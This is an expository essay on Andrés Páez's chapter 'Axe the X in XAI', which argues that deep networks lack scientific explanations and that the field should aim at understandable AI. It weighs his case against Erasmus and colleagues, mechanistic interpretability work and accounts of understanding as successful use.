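# Andrés Páez's "Axe the X in XAI: A Plea for Understandable AI"

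## The paper and the dispute it answers

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods meant to make AI models and their outputs intelligible to people. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Andrés Páez, a philosopher at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, argues that the field cannot reach its goal because the outputs of deep neural networks have no explanation in the sense used by philosophers of science. He proposes "understandable AI" as a better name and aim, and would judge the field's methods by what they enable users to do with a system.

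Páez posted the text on the preprint server arXiv on 1 March 2024. It is now chapter 7 of Durán and Pozzi's *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026), an open-access collection and volume 527 of Springer's Synthese Library. Springer released the ebook in December 2025. The chapter opens the book's part on scientific explanation. Chapter 8, Buijsman's *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (2026), disputes the same opponents' narrower claim that a neural network is a causal system. Buijsman's chapter is numbered 6 in the preprint's cross-references, which predate the book's final order.

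A change in the abstract matters more. On arXiv, Páez credits his account of understanding to the philosophers of science Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, and explains success in using a system as success "in drawing correct inferences from it". In the copy on PhilArchive, a repository for philosophy papers, he adds Henk de Regt as a source and drops that explanation. Dropping it fits the body of the chapter better, because there Páez also counts repairing a system, profiting from it or gaming it as signs of understanding.

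### A refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a deep neural network on records of its past loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, age, credit history and number of family members, and whether they repaid. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, until the outputs fit the records. A new applicant's data then passes through many layers of units, each of which transforms what it receives. These transformations are non-linear, so the effect of a higher income depends on all the other inputs. The final output is a refusal. The network is called an opaque model because people cannot easily follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can see every weight.

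Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and whatever does the explaining the explanans. Researchers in XAI work with two explananda. Local methods explain a single output, here the refusal of this applicant's loan. A counterfactual method searches for a change in the input that would have changed the output, and might find that the network would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 4,000 euros more. LIME, another widely used local method, varies the applicant's figures slightly, records how the output changes, and lists the features that made the most difference. For images, a saliency map marks the parts of the picture that most affected the output.

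Global methods address the behaviour of the whole model, for every possible applicant. Most of them produce a surrogate model, a simpler model built to approximate the opaque one. If f is the network, x an applicant's figures and M the surrogate, the aim is M(x) ≈ f(x), and the surrogate's fidelity is how closely the two match. The bank's surrogate might be a decision tree with four or five questions about income and missed payments, which a loan officer could work through by hand. Páez's global category also includes methods that pick out typical or influential cases from the training data.

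Much of the dispute is about the factivity condition, which requires everything stated in an explanation to be true. Without it, the phlogiston theory of combustion and Ptolemy's astronomy would qualify as genuine explanations. The decision tree, like the network, classifies the applicant as refused, and it does so because her income is below 30,000 euros and she has missed two payments. The network contains no such rule. The tree may be very useful to the loan officer, but it gives a false account of how the network arrived at its output, so anyone who accepts the factivity condition has to deny that the tree explains the refusal.

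### The 2019 paper

Páez first argued for a change of goal in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2019. He argued that XAI needs an account of understanding before anything else, because people explain a model to make it understandable to those with a stake in it. Researchers who cannot say what it is to understand a model therefore have no well-defined target for their methods. Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon, who shaped the modern theory of explanation, had held that philosophers should get explanation right and leave understanding, as a by-product, to psychology. Páez answered that starting with explanation suits AI only if explanations there share enough with explanations in science, and he gave three reasons for abandoning this approach.

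The most radical concerns truth. Objective theories of explanation assume that a researcher has access to the inner workings of a thing, or to the complete causal or probabilistic context around it, and Páez held that opaque models block that access. A researcher can give a true description of the general design and purpose of the bank's network, but can't trace a particular refusal to a path through its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Páez adopted the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that understanding requires less, because a representation can be literally false and still convey it. A subway map changes the distances and the course of the tunnels to make the system easier to grasp, but it must still show the right lines and stations.

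Páez originally supported this argument by calling deep neural networks stochastic, citing the randomness that developers introduce when they select data and train the network. But a network produced by a random process need not behave randomly, and in the 2024 chapter Páez himself says that the trained model "does not behave stochastically". That leaves the harder claim that nobody can turn a complete list of weights into a true account of a single output.

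His next reason was that explanations in AI have a different audience from those in science. A novice in the sciences can hope to become an expert and master the best explanations. Nobody expects a doctor, parole officer or loan officer who uses an opaque model to acquire a computer scientist's knowledge of it, and the same is true of a refused loan applicant. Yet Páez complained that many researchers build explanatory models that suit themselves. He wanted them to use psychologists' findings on how people ask questions and evaluate answers to guide their work.

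The remaining reason was trust. Several authors had argued that people need an explanation of an output before they can trust it. Páez replied that even an accurate model and a clear explanation are not enough, because trusting an output means deciding to accept it and act on it, and that decision depends on a person's interests, goals, resources and aversion to risk. Two loan officers with identical information about the network may reasonably differ on whether to trust its output if one of them would be held personally responsible for a bad loan. When little is at stake, as with a film recommendation, most people will not care how the system works.

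Only the argument about truth implies that opaque models have no explanations. Even if every refusal came with a true and complete explanation, audiences would still differ and trust would still depend on the stakes. An opponent can therefore accept Páez's other arguments and still reject his central claim.

### The reply: networks already have explanations

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) explicitly oppose Páez's 2019 paper. They argue that neural networks are already explainable by existing standards in the philosophy of science.

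Erasmus and colleagues were concerned with medicine, where many people believe that accuracy trades off against explainability. If accurate systems have to be complex, complex systems are less explainable, and people cannot assess the trustworthiness of what they cannot explain, then, oddly, greater accuracy makes it harder to tell whether a system deserves trust. Erasmus and colleagues blame this problem on writers on machine learning who use "explainability", "understandability" and "interpretability" interchangeably.

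On their analysis, an explanation has an explanandum, an explanans and a process that connects the two. The process may be a deduction from laws, an inference from statistical laws, or a description of causes or mechanisms, depending on which of four established accounts one prefers. None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. From this they derive the indefeasibility thesis, the claim that added complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable.

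A deductive explanation derives x, a description of the phenomenon, from a law L and observations E. If we replace L with more detailed laws L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ that jointly entail it, x still follows, because the detailed laws give us L, and L with E gives us x. They illustrate this with a steel bearing that moves across a table when someone brings a magnet near. The simple explanation cites the attraction between magnetic fields and ferrous metals. A fuller one, which adds the initial distance, the friction of the surface and the laws of motion, is more tiresome to read but is still an explanation.

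The thesis guarantees only that an explanation remains an explanation when something is added to it. Someone who explains why salt dissolved and adds a remark about salt under a magic spell has made the explanation worse, but still has one. Someone who asserts that only enchanted salt dissolves has replaced a true premise with a false one and no longer has an explanation. More importantly for the dispute with Páez, the thesis does not guarantee that there was an explanation to begin with. For that, Erasmus and colleagues need an actual network and an actual explanans.

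They use as an example a system that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to assess the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. It is an 18-layer convolutional network, a type common in image classification. The developers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and used 41,479 of the images for training and 8,977 for testing. The network sorts each image into one of four standard categories, from fatty to dense. In the test it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time, and 87% when the only choice was between dense and non-dense. In use at the hospital, these figures rose to 90% and 94%.

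To explain why the network put a mammogram in a given category, one lists the numbers that encode the image, the network's architecture, the weight attached to every node and the route along every connection. The classification follows from these and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. No radiologist could take in such a list, but Erasmus and colleagues regard this as a limitation of radiologists and hold that the list is still an explanation, even if people don't understand it.

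Here they draw two claims from recent work about understanding. To understand a phenomenon, one must have an explanation of it and also meet some further condition that does not depend on the explanation alone, such as grasping it. Philosophers disagree about what grasping involves, but it varies from person to person, and an engineer may grasp an explanation that a doctor cannot. Complexity can therefore prevent understanding. It follows that people can explain things they do not understand, but cannot understand things they cannot explain. The latter claim contradicts the 2019 paper as directly as anything they say about networks, since Páez had argued that some paths to understanding bypass explanation altogether.

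### Interpretation as a step between explanations

If the explanations exist and people cannot follow them, the remedy is to produce easier ones. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as using one explanation to obtain another that is easier to understand. A model is interpretable if someone can do this for it.

They sort interpretations in three ways. A total interpretation changes every part of the explanation, for example by replacing an unexplained variable v throughout with "radiologically white tissue". A partial interpretation leaves part of the explanation unchanged. Most often it keeps the explanandum and supplies a new explanans, but it may also keep both and find a shorter deduction.

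An interpretation is local if the new explanation covers only a subset of what the old one covered. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, h(x) = |x|, the simpler f(x) = x explains all its outputs for positive inputs. In the extreme case, an interpretation of the mammogram classifier covers a single patient's image and may just mark the pixels that most affected the category.

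Finally, the new explanation may be isomorphic to the old one, with the same structure in more familiar terms, or it may only approximate it. A surrogate model is an approximation. It replaces the network's function with a simpler one that gives similar outputs, for instance by keeping the squared difference between the two functions' outputs small across the range of inputs.

This is a neat way to find room for the tools of XAI, and it means researchers should say which explanation they started from. One weakness is its treatment of surrogate models. Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, but a surrogate that merely approximates the network does not describe how the network works. Either the product of such an interpretation is not an explanation, or it is held to a lower standard of accuracy. Páez makes this objection, arguing that surrogate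 models cannot count as genuine explanations for anyone who wants explanations to be true.

### The shape of Páez's answer

In the first half of the 2024 chapter, Páez argues that the claim that opaque models are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes or states that produce an output, whether or not anybody knows them, because every output has an explanation in that sense. It is false if it means that someone can always write an explanatory text, a true description of where the output came from.

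Páez's opponents, Erasmus and colleagues, considered the trivial reading and rejected it because people who call for explainable AI are asking for something a researcher can state. In the negative half of the paper, Páez therefore focuses on the explanatory text, and on whether a list of weights like the one for the mammogram classifier is a true explanation that people can give. He goes through the four accounts of explanation and answers no for each.

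In the second half of the paper, Páez asks what XAI should aim at instead. Researchers could stipulate a meaning for "explanation", which he thinks arbitrary, or keep the word and drop the factivity condition. He prefers to stop looking for a single meaning and ask whether a method gives its users understanding, a position he had already defended in 2019. He considers it largely irrelevant whether anyone then calls the method an explanation. He now adds a test for understanding, which is that people understand a system to the extent that they can successfully use their knowledge of its parts and of how those parts depend on one another.

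## Scientific explanation and why Páez denies it to neural networks

Páez and his opponents both set aside the trivial sense of "explanation", in which whatever produced an output explains it. They disagree about whether someone can always state a true explanation of a network's output, and about what such an explanation requires. Erasmus and colleagues require only that a researcher can write down a true text of the right form, even if nobody can follow it. Páez often requires more. He also has the harder task, because he must show that none of the four accounts of explanation applies to networks. His opponents claim that all four do, but one would be enough to make networks explainable.

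### Deduction from laws

Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the event:

```
L1, L2, …, Ln     general laws
C1, C2, …, Ck     particular facts
-----------------
E                 the event to be explained
```

E must follow deductively from the premises, the deduction must depend on at least one of the laws, and every premise must be true. In Erasmus and colleagues' list for the mammogram classifier, the description of the network takes the place of the laws, the image provides the particular facts, and the resulting category is E.

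It is easier to judge this proposal with a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂).

ReLU, a function common in real networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (1, 2), the hidden units take the values 1 and 2, and the output is 2·1 + 3·2 = 8. This calculation has the form of Hempel's schema, since the output follows from the formula and the input.

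Páez objects that in a real network nobody can connect the weights with the features of the input, because the inputs interact. In a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for example, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the unit's output if x₂ is 0, and adds nothing if x₂ is 5. With thousands of such units in sequence, no single lawlike statement captures what a higher income contributes to the bank's decision. That is true, but Hempel's schema requires that E follow from true premises, which it does however many units there are. The schema does not require a statement of what each input contributes. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that Páez has shown only that the explanation is hard to understand, which they already grant.

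His next objection concerns truth. Páez holds that nobody has direct access to the hidden layers, so nobody can verify the weights or know that a proposed text is true. He supports this with the problem of model identifiability, which he takes from a standard textbook on deep learning. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks often fail this test, and so does the small one above:

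| Version | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | Output at (1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | ReLU(x₁) = 1, outgoing weight 2 | ReLU(x₂) = 2, outgoing weight 3 | 2·1 + 3·2 = 8 |
| Swapped | ReLU(x₂) = 2, outgoing weight 3 | ReLU(x₁) = 1, outgoing weight 2 | 3·2 + 2·1 = 8 |
| Rescaled | ReLU(2x₁) = 2, outgoing weight 1 | ReLU(x₂) = 2, outgoing weight 3 | 1·2 + 3·2 = 8 |

The swapped version exchanges the two hidden units together with their weights. The rescaled version doubles the weight going into one unit and halves the weight coming out. All three versions give the same output for every input, not just (1, 2), so no amount of data could show which one is running. The problem grows quickly in larger networks. Ten hidden units can be arranged in more than three million orders, and rescaling works with any positive number.

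But this matters only to someone who has to infer the weights from the data. A bank that trained its own network can open the file of weights and see whether unit A has an outgoing weight of 2, 3 or 1.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the opposite premise to Páez's. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the internal components and computations that produce a network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers in this field know the weights and architecture exactly, can repeat an experiment perfectly, and can change any value at any point in the calculation to see what happens. They also note that a step-by-step record of the calculation is a formal proof that this input yields this output. Such a record exists for every network. They call it the "straightforward explanation",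 but say it is usually not a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Erasmus and colleagues said something similar about the list of weights.

Páez could reply that some people don't have the file, such as the refused applicant or a hospital that bought its software from a vendor. They are in the position he describes, but they would also be in it if the bank or vendor used a secret paper checklist, so their trouble comes from secrecy rather than from neural networks.

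Páez could make better use of identifiability. If three sets of weights give the same output for every input, the differences between them don't affect the decision. A list of weights would then be a bad explanation, because it is full of detail that a good one would leave out. This would not much trouble Erasmus and colleagues, who accept that an explanation with irrelevant additions is still an explanation.

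Páez's remaining objection is that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel denied that a law could be a finite conjunction of statements about particular things, and Páez says that a description of a trained network is such a conjunction, for example "this weight is 2 and that weight is 3". A network is a custom-made artefact with a single purpose. Its input features need not correspond to natural kinds, the divisions that scientists find in nature, although he allows that they probably do in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

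Páez has a stronger case here. Even Erasmus and colleagues put "law" in quotation marks when they apply the word to the function a network has learned. Still, the formula for that function covers infinitely many inputs, so it is not a summary of finitely many cases. Páez himself calls models "akin to a law of nature" because they admit infinitely many input-output pairs, which is hard to reconcile with his later remark that there is nothing general in a trained model. But the formula describes one bank's network, so it lacks the other feature Hempel wanted in a law, freedom from reference to particular things.

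So the objection succeeds against Hempel's account as Hempel stated it. But Páez says that philosophers now regard that account as a museum piece. A network's failure to fit a definition that philosophers have largely given up is weak evidence that its outputs have no explanation.

### Does a trained network behave randomly?

Before turning to the weights, Páez considers laws that would link inputs directly to outputs. He rejects them because no class of inputs produces the correct decision every time, and because the same inputs may produce different predictions. The first reason is irrelevant, because a network that labels a particular cat as a dog every time is wrong but predictable, and someone could still explain the mistake.

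Páez's complaint about differing predictions conflicts with his own view, which is correct, that a trained model is not stochastic. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, just as f always gives 8 at (1, 2).

Randomness enters elsewhere, but not in a way that gives Páez an argument against deducing an output from the weights of a given network. If the bank retrains its network from a different random start, the new network may refuse a different applicant. LIME varies the applicant's figures at random, so its list of important features can change from one run to the next. A chatbot can give two answers to the same question because the software around the network draws words at random from the probabilities the network outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise separate the model from the larger system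 that contains it.

### Statistical laws

Hempel's inductive-statistical account replaces strict laws with statistical ones. A law now has the form p(P|Q) = r, where r is the probability of P given Q and must be high enough for people to expect the event. Erasmus and colleagues explain a patient's breast cancer, for example, by citing her mutated BRCA1 gene and the higher risk that goes with it. They use the same account to explain why the mammogram classifier's classifications are accurate, taking the statistical laws from the training process and the facts from the nature of the training images.

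Páez answers that this changes the subject, because Hempel wanted to explain individual events. Erasmus and colleagues also do not say how details of training become statistical laws. If they went back to explaining single outputs, the obvious law would be that the network usually labels pictures of cats as cats. This only restates that the network is reliable, which its developers already knew from testing it. A law linking features of the picture to the label would be more informative, but image networks largely learn their own features, so someone would first have to identify them. LIME does this for one image at a time, and its results do not carry over to similar images.

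Páez is right about this. Telling an applicant that the network is correct 95% of the time doesn't explain why the bank refused her. But this does only limited damage to his opponents' position, because they think the accounts suit different questions, and they can explain single outputs by deduction.

### Causes and mechanisms

On Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, people explain an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world, which consists of processes and their interactions. Unlike a moving shadow, a causal process such as a sound wave carries a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time. Processes interact when they meet and change each other, as in noise cancellation, where one sound wave meets another with the opposite phase.

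The new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, require an explanation to describe, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon. For example, a biologist explains protein synthesis by describing what ribosomes, messenger RNA and other molecules do, from the binding of the RNA to the release of the finished protein.

Erasmus and colleagues apply both accounts to the classifier. On one account, the operations of each layer are causal processes and the signals between nodes are interactions. On the other, nodes and layers are entities, signalling is an activity, and the mechanism runs from the input image to the final classification. They could also describe the computer's circuits, but they see no reason to go deeper than the network's architecture unless its outputs turn out to depend on the hardware.

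Páez regards all this as analogy, because the network is a mathematical function whose nodes pass on numbers, not energy or momentum. Talk of neurons and signals may help people, but an analogy is not a true description, so it fails the factivity condition. The new mechanists also identify entities and activities by their physical properties in space and time, and the nodes of a mathematical function have no such properties.

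There are real causes in the computer's circuits, but Páez says that nobody could match them with the operations in the hidden layers. This is too strong, because engineers design chips so that particular voltages stand for particular numbers, and programs wouldn't run properly otherwise. His better point comes from the philosopher Juan Durán, who argues that each run of an algorithm uses different physical elements. A description of the electrical events in one run would then be a poor guide to the next, even when the network performs the same calculation.

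Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that the parts of a mechanism need not have a known physical make-up. He draws on Gualtiero Piccinini's account of the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. Even an unbuilt Turing machine has a tape that stores letters and a device that reads and writes them, and the organised activity of these parts explains what the machine computes. Rabiza thinks the same holds for neural networks, though he concedes that such accounts omit physical detail and calls them "mechanism sketches".

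His best evidence is a 2021 study at OpenAI by Cammarata and colleagues of a family of ten neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers traced the connections back towards the input and concluded that earlier neurons detect simple edges, which later neurons combine into lines and then into curves. This account is a readable text about the hidden layers. The researchers then put it to a test it could have failed, by setting the weights of a blank network by hand according to this account. The resulting curve detectors closely resembled those that had emerged in training.

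Páez could answer that ten neurons are a tiny part of a network with 22 layers and more than five million parameters, and that knowing how they detect curves does not explain why the network gave a particular photograph a particular label. Rabiza grants much of this, acknowledging that the components of a large network may depend on one another so heavily that researchers cannot take it apart, and that mechanistic analysis may in practice be limited to small subsystems. Páez could also insist that a sketch is not a mechanism in the new mechanists' sense. Even so, researchers have described and rebuilt a piece of the hidden layers, which makes it hard to maintain that those layers are closed to inspection.

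Ayonrinde and Jaburi say such work should be "explanatorily faithful". An explanation meets this standard to the extent that it matches the network's values at every layer as well as its outputs. Someone who mistook the original network in the table for the swapped one would predict every output correctly but give the hidden values as (2, 1) instead of (1, 2). Fidelity, the usual measure for surrogate models, would not reveal the mistake because it compares only outputs.

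Páez's best reply is that a complete record of a calculation is far from an account that people can follow. To get from one to the other, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weaker form holds that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of systems such as neural networks. They offer no argument for it, and they accept that their field would be in serious trouble if networks relied on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms.

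### Whole models and mathematical explanation

All four accounts concern how to explain single events. Páez points out that even if they worked, they would explain a single refusal but not the model that produced it, which global methods address. His opponents could add an account of how to explain laws, but Hempel and Paul Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they could not solve that problem, and Páez thinks the situation is no better today. An exchange in 2022 concerned Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, on which people explain by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A critic argued that a network with a vast number of weights and one narrow task fails this test. Páez sets aside Erasmus and Brunet's defence because he thinks it depends on their case for deductive explanation.

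Buijsman agrees with Páez that a network is a mathematical object. If a faulty chip made a computer print 7 for the input (1, 2), we would say that the computer had malfunctioned, and f(1, 2) would still be 8. But Buijsman denies that explanation requires causes. He thinks people explain an output by showing how it depends on other things. For example, if x₁ had been 2, the output would have been 10.

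The same approach applies to whole models. Some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin, and researchers traced this to training data that was mostly light-skinned faces. With more representative data, the gap became much smaller.

Mathematical dependence creates a difficulty because it runs in both directions. If the output is 8 and x₂ is 2, then x₁ must be 1, but nobody would say that the output explains the input. Buijsman answers that any computer running the network must have the input before it can calculate the output, and he uses that order to determine the direction of explanation.

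Páez also discusses explanations that do not refer to any particular network. Computer scientists have proved that, except in special cases, no system can simultaneously satisfy three common statistical definitions of fairness between two groups. This explains why a system made perfectly fair by one definition fails another, regardless of how it works internally.

Páez's arguments against the four accounts do not apply to this proposal. He even says that a counterfactual account would have been a more natural choice for Erasmus and colleagues, since it does not depend on physical laws or mechanisms. They did not use the best-known version because they thought it lets pragmatic considerations into the definition of an explanation.

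Páez also objects that genuine counterfactuals need laws or a full causal model to determine what is possible. This is a serious problem if the refused applicant wants to know what would happen if she took a better-paid job, since the new job might also change her debts and credit history. If she only wants to know what the network would have output for different figures, the bank can enter those figures and find out.

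## Understanding as the ability to use what one knows

After rejecting the four accounts of scientific explanation, Páez must stipulate a definition of "explanation" for machine learning, drop the factivity condition, or give up on a single meaning for the term.

A stipulated definition of explanation looks unworkable to Páez. Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018 and found researchers offering sets of rules, decision trees and typical examples as explanations. They wanted more work on a common formal definition, which Páez doubts anyone will find.

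Dropping the factivity condition would bring XAI close to the pragmatic theories of Peter Achinstein and Bas van Fraassen, which hold that whether something is an explanation depends partly on who is asking and why. Páez grants that these theories have helped to clarify what people want from explanations of AI. But he worries that researchers who follow them tend to record how people use the word "explanation" and say little about what should count as one. A false story might then pass as an explanation because it satisfied its audience.

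Páez takes the only option left, which is that the common feature of XAI methods is that they provide understanding. Rule lists, diagrams and sets of examples can all remain part of XAI as long as they help users understand the system.

Páez wants to rename the field and its goal. Besides "understandable AI", he would accept "interpretable machine learning", a label that David Watson and Luciano Floridi use. He thinks it hardly matters whether anyone calls a particular method an explanation, but he objects to the field's present name because it confuses people about what the field is for. His opponents, for example, took the word "explainable" at face value and looked for theories of explanation to match. "Interpretable" is not much better, because Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something one does to an explanation.

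The goal is not new, since the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) had already called understandability the field's most essential concept. The proposal is also in tension with a manifesto that Páez had co-signed a few months earlier. In that manifesto, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) recommended defining the field's terms "once and for all" and warned that completely new usages tend to add to the confusion. In the chapter, Páez says that no amount of conceptual analysis will produce a clear definition of "explanation", though he was one of the manifesto's 19 authors and may not have written that part of it.

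Six months after Páez posted his text, Abbass, Crockett and colleagues (2024) separately called for "understandable AI" in a journal editorial, *From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) to Understandable Artificial Intelligence (uAI)*. They called explainable AI a "trap" because some researchers had come to see it as an end rather than a means. Someone who believes that every network has an explanation could agree with this complaint about priorities, whereas Páez's case for the new name depends partly on denying that networks have explanations.

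### From knowing to understanding

Páez follows philosophers who distinguish understanding from knowledge. A person can know that their coffee is cold by taking a sip, but to understand why it is cold, they have to connect its temperature with the laws of thermodynamics.

Páez takes a fuller example from Henk de Regt. A student is asked why global warming happens and correctly answers that there is more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. She knows the cause but may only have memorised it. To understand global warming, she also needs a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect, so that she can see how the carbon dioxide leads to warming. Páez used a similar example in 2019, in which a man has often heard in the media that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on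 the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

Philosophers often say that such people have not "grasped" how things are connected. Páez replaces this metaphor with a test of whether they can successfully use what they know.

The test has two main sources. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences. Someone who understands a thing can say what would have happened if circumstances had been different, what would happen if something changed, and how to bring about a desired result. De Regt treats understanding as a skill, one of whose most important uses is building simplified models of complicated phenomena. Páez adds the abilities to repair a system, improve it, profit from it and game it.

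Take again the small network f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂), and suppose that three people try to predict its outputs:

| Person | Belief about the network | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (2, 2) | Prediction for (−3, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | (1, 2) gives 8 | 8 | none | none |
| Ben | It computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Carla | It computes f | 8 | 10 | 6 |

Ann knows a fact about the network but can do nothing else with it. Ben can answer new questions and say that raising x₂ by 1 has more effect than raising x₁ by 1, but he gets the last prediction wrong because he overlooked that ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Only Carla gets everything right.

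Understanding therefore comes in degrees. For Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, it grows with the number and precision of the correct inferences a person can make, though some inferences matter more than others.

Understanding also depends on context. If the inputs are a borrower's income and savings, which are never negative, Ben understands the network well enough for the bank's purposes. An engineer who wants to reuse the network on other data needs to know what Carla knows. Páez also accepts De Regt's claim that standards of understanding change through history. In the seventeenth century, most people thought mechanics was intelligible only if bodies acted on one another by contact. After Newton's success with gravity, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that context affects which questions a person should be able to answer, but that whether the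 answers are correct is objective.

Others can check whether someone understands, because the criterion is what that person can do. Ylikoski calls understanding "a behavioral concept", since we judge whether someone has the right picture of a thing by how well they perform, not the other way round. He and Kuorikoski also distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how deeply they understand things, so a user's report that a method made everything clear is weak evidence. Asking the user what the network would do with a new applicant is a better test.

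### What changed after 2019

In 2019 Páez distinguished three types of understanding. Understanding-why concerns a particular fact, such as a network's refusal of a loan. Objectual understanding concerns a whole system, such as the network itself. Functional understanding concerns what a thing is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs, regardless of its internal workings. In an example he borrowed from Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, we understand an alarm clock functionally if we say that it beeps because its owner set it to wake her, and we understand its mechanism if we say that it beeps because a circuit has connected the buzzer to the power.

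Páez argued earlier that understanding why is objectual understanding on a small scale, because nobody can answer what-if questions about a refusal without some grasp of the system behind it. He no longer relies on these labels in the chapter, but still holds that users need to see how a system's parts fit together to make sense of a single output.

Páez's view of what understanding is has changed more. In 2019 he described the goal of XAI as a "mental state" and treated the ability to manipulate a system as a sign of it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, whose account he now draws on, deny that understanding is a mental state. They allow that a good mental model may be a precondition, but hold that whether someone understands depends on their performance. Páez does not say that he has changed his view, and in places he still calls use a "sign" of understanding. His old and new positions are compatible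 if performance is only evidence of a mental state, but not if understanding consists in performance. He leans toward the second view when he says that success supplies the "conditions of satisfaction" for grasping.

The difference matters for people who learn by trial and error. A loan officer might spend months changing applicants' figures and watching the network's output. In 2019 Páez denied that this was genuine counterfactual reasoning, because people who do it generalise from a weak base of cases and do not know how the model works. But he now quotes with approval Ylikoski's view that the ability may have various grounds as long as the performance is correct. If the officer reliably predicts what the network will do with unfamiliar applicants, she understands it to that extent.

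Functional understanding raises a similar difficulty. In 2019 Páez thought XAI should aim for more than this. People who have only functional understanding must trust the network "as one trusts a reliable oracle". They can't tell whether the patterns it has learned will hold for future data, and they can't assign responsibility when it causes harm. In 2023 Longo and colleagues, including Páez, took a softer view, writing that functional understanding might be enough for most users in many cases. In the chapter Páez describes the similarity between a surrogate model and its network as functional, an idea he takes from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. He now says that understanding function means being able to build or use a model and get the desired result from it.

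Part of the conflict is verbal. The functional understanding that Páez criticised in 2019 came from methods that treat one output at a time, whereas a surrogate has parts, such as the questions in a decision tree, and a user can see how they combine across many cases. But these are parts of the surrogate, which its builders matched to the network's outputs and not to its hidden layers. Users therefore still learn only how the network's outputs vary with its inputs, though in a more organised form. Páez faced this problem in 2019 too, when he recommended such models as the best route to objectual understanding. He can reconcile the two papers by saying that users need a broad, systematic functional understanding and not a piecemeal one. He would then have to admit that his warnings about future data and responsibility apply to surrogate models too.

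### Does understanding require an explanation?

De Regt's account is difficult for Páez to rely on because it ties understanding to explanation. Erasmus and colleagues quote de Regt's definition to support their claim that people cannot understand what they cannot explain. On that definition, people understand a phenomenon scientifically only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory and is empirically adequate and internally consistent. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also link understanding to explanation. They hold that successful explanations convey the ability to answer what-if questions, which is the ability Páez wants XAI methods to give users.

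Páez does not discuss De Regt's definition in the chapter. He comes closest to replying in the 2019 paper, where he uses Peter Lipton's examples of understanding without explanation. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, may come to understand why a planet sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, even if she can't put it into words. This shows that people can understand something without stating an explanation, but not that they can understand something that has no explanation. Páez concedes that one could turn what she has learned into an explicit causal explanation.

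Páez could keep De Regt's idea of understanding as a skill without accepting his definition of explanation. But that definition is more compatible with surrogate models than it appears. It does not require an explanation to be true, so a decision tree that closely matches the network's outputs might qualify. If it did, networks would have explanations in the sense used by one of the philosophers Páez relies on most. This would mean dropping the factivity condition, the option Páez passed over, and would give researchers a reason to keep the X in XAI.

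### Must understanding be true to the facts?

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski write that "our notion of understanding is factive" because understanding requires drawing correct inferences. Páez rejects this. He says that experience cannot confirm many counterfactual statements, and that people can accept them only as possible consequences of a theory or causal model, which is never absolutely certain.

This confuses truth with proof, since a claim about what would have happened may be true even if nobody can prove it. Such claims are often easy to check for neural networks, because anyone with access to the network can enter the altered figures. Ben's prediction of 0 is wrong even on a pragmatic view of understanding.

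Páez's better argument draws on Elgin's idea that a representation can be "true enough", meaning that its departures from the truth make no difference to the purpose at hand. The same representation may be true enough for one purpose but not for another. In 2019 he gave the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that she therefore cannot understand the collapse. He was answering Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who blames vandals for burning down his house when the cause was faulty wiring, and who plainly does not understand the fire.

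Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can account for both cases. The engineer's theory gives her the right answers about the bridge, such as whether a thicker beam would have held. The homeowner would wrongly conclude that a better lock would have saved his house.

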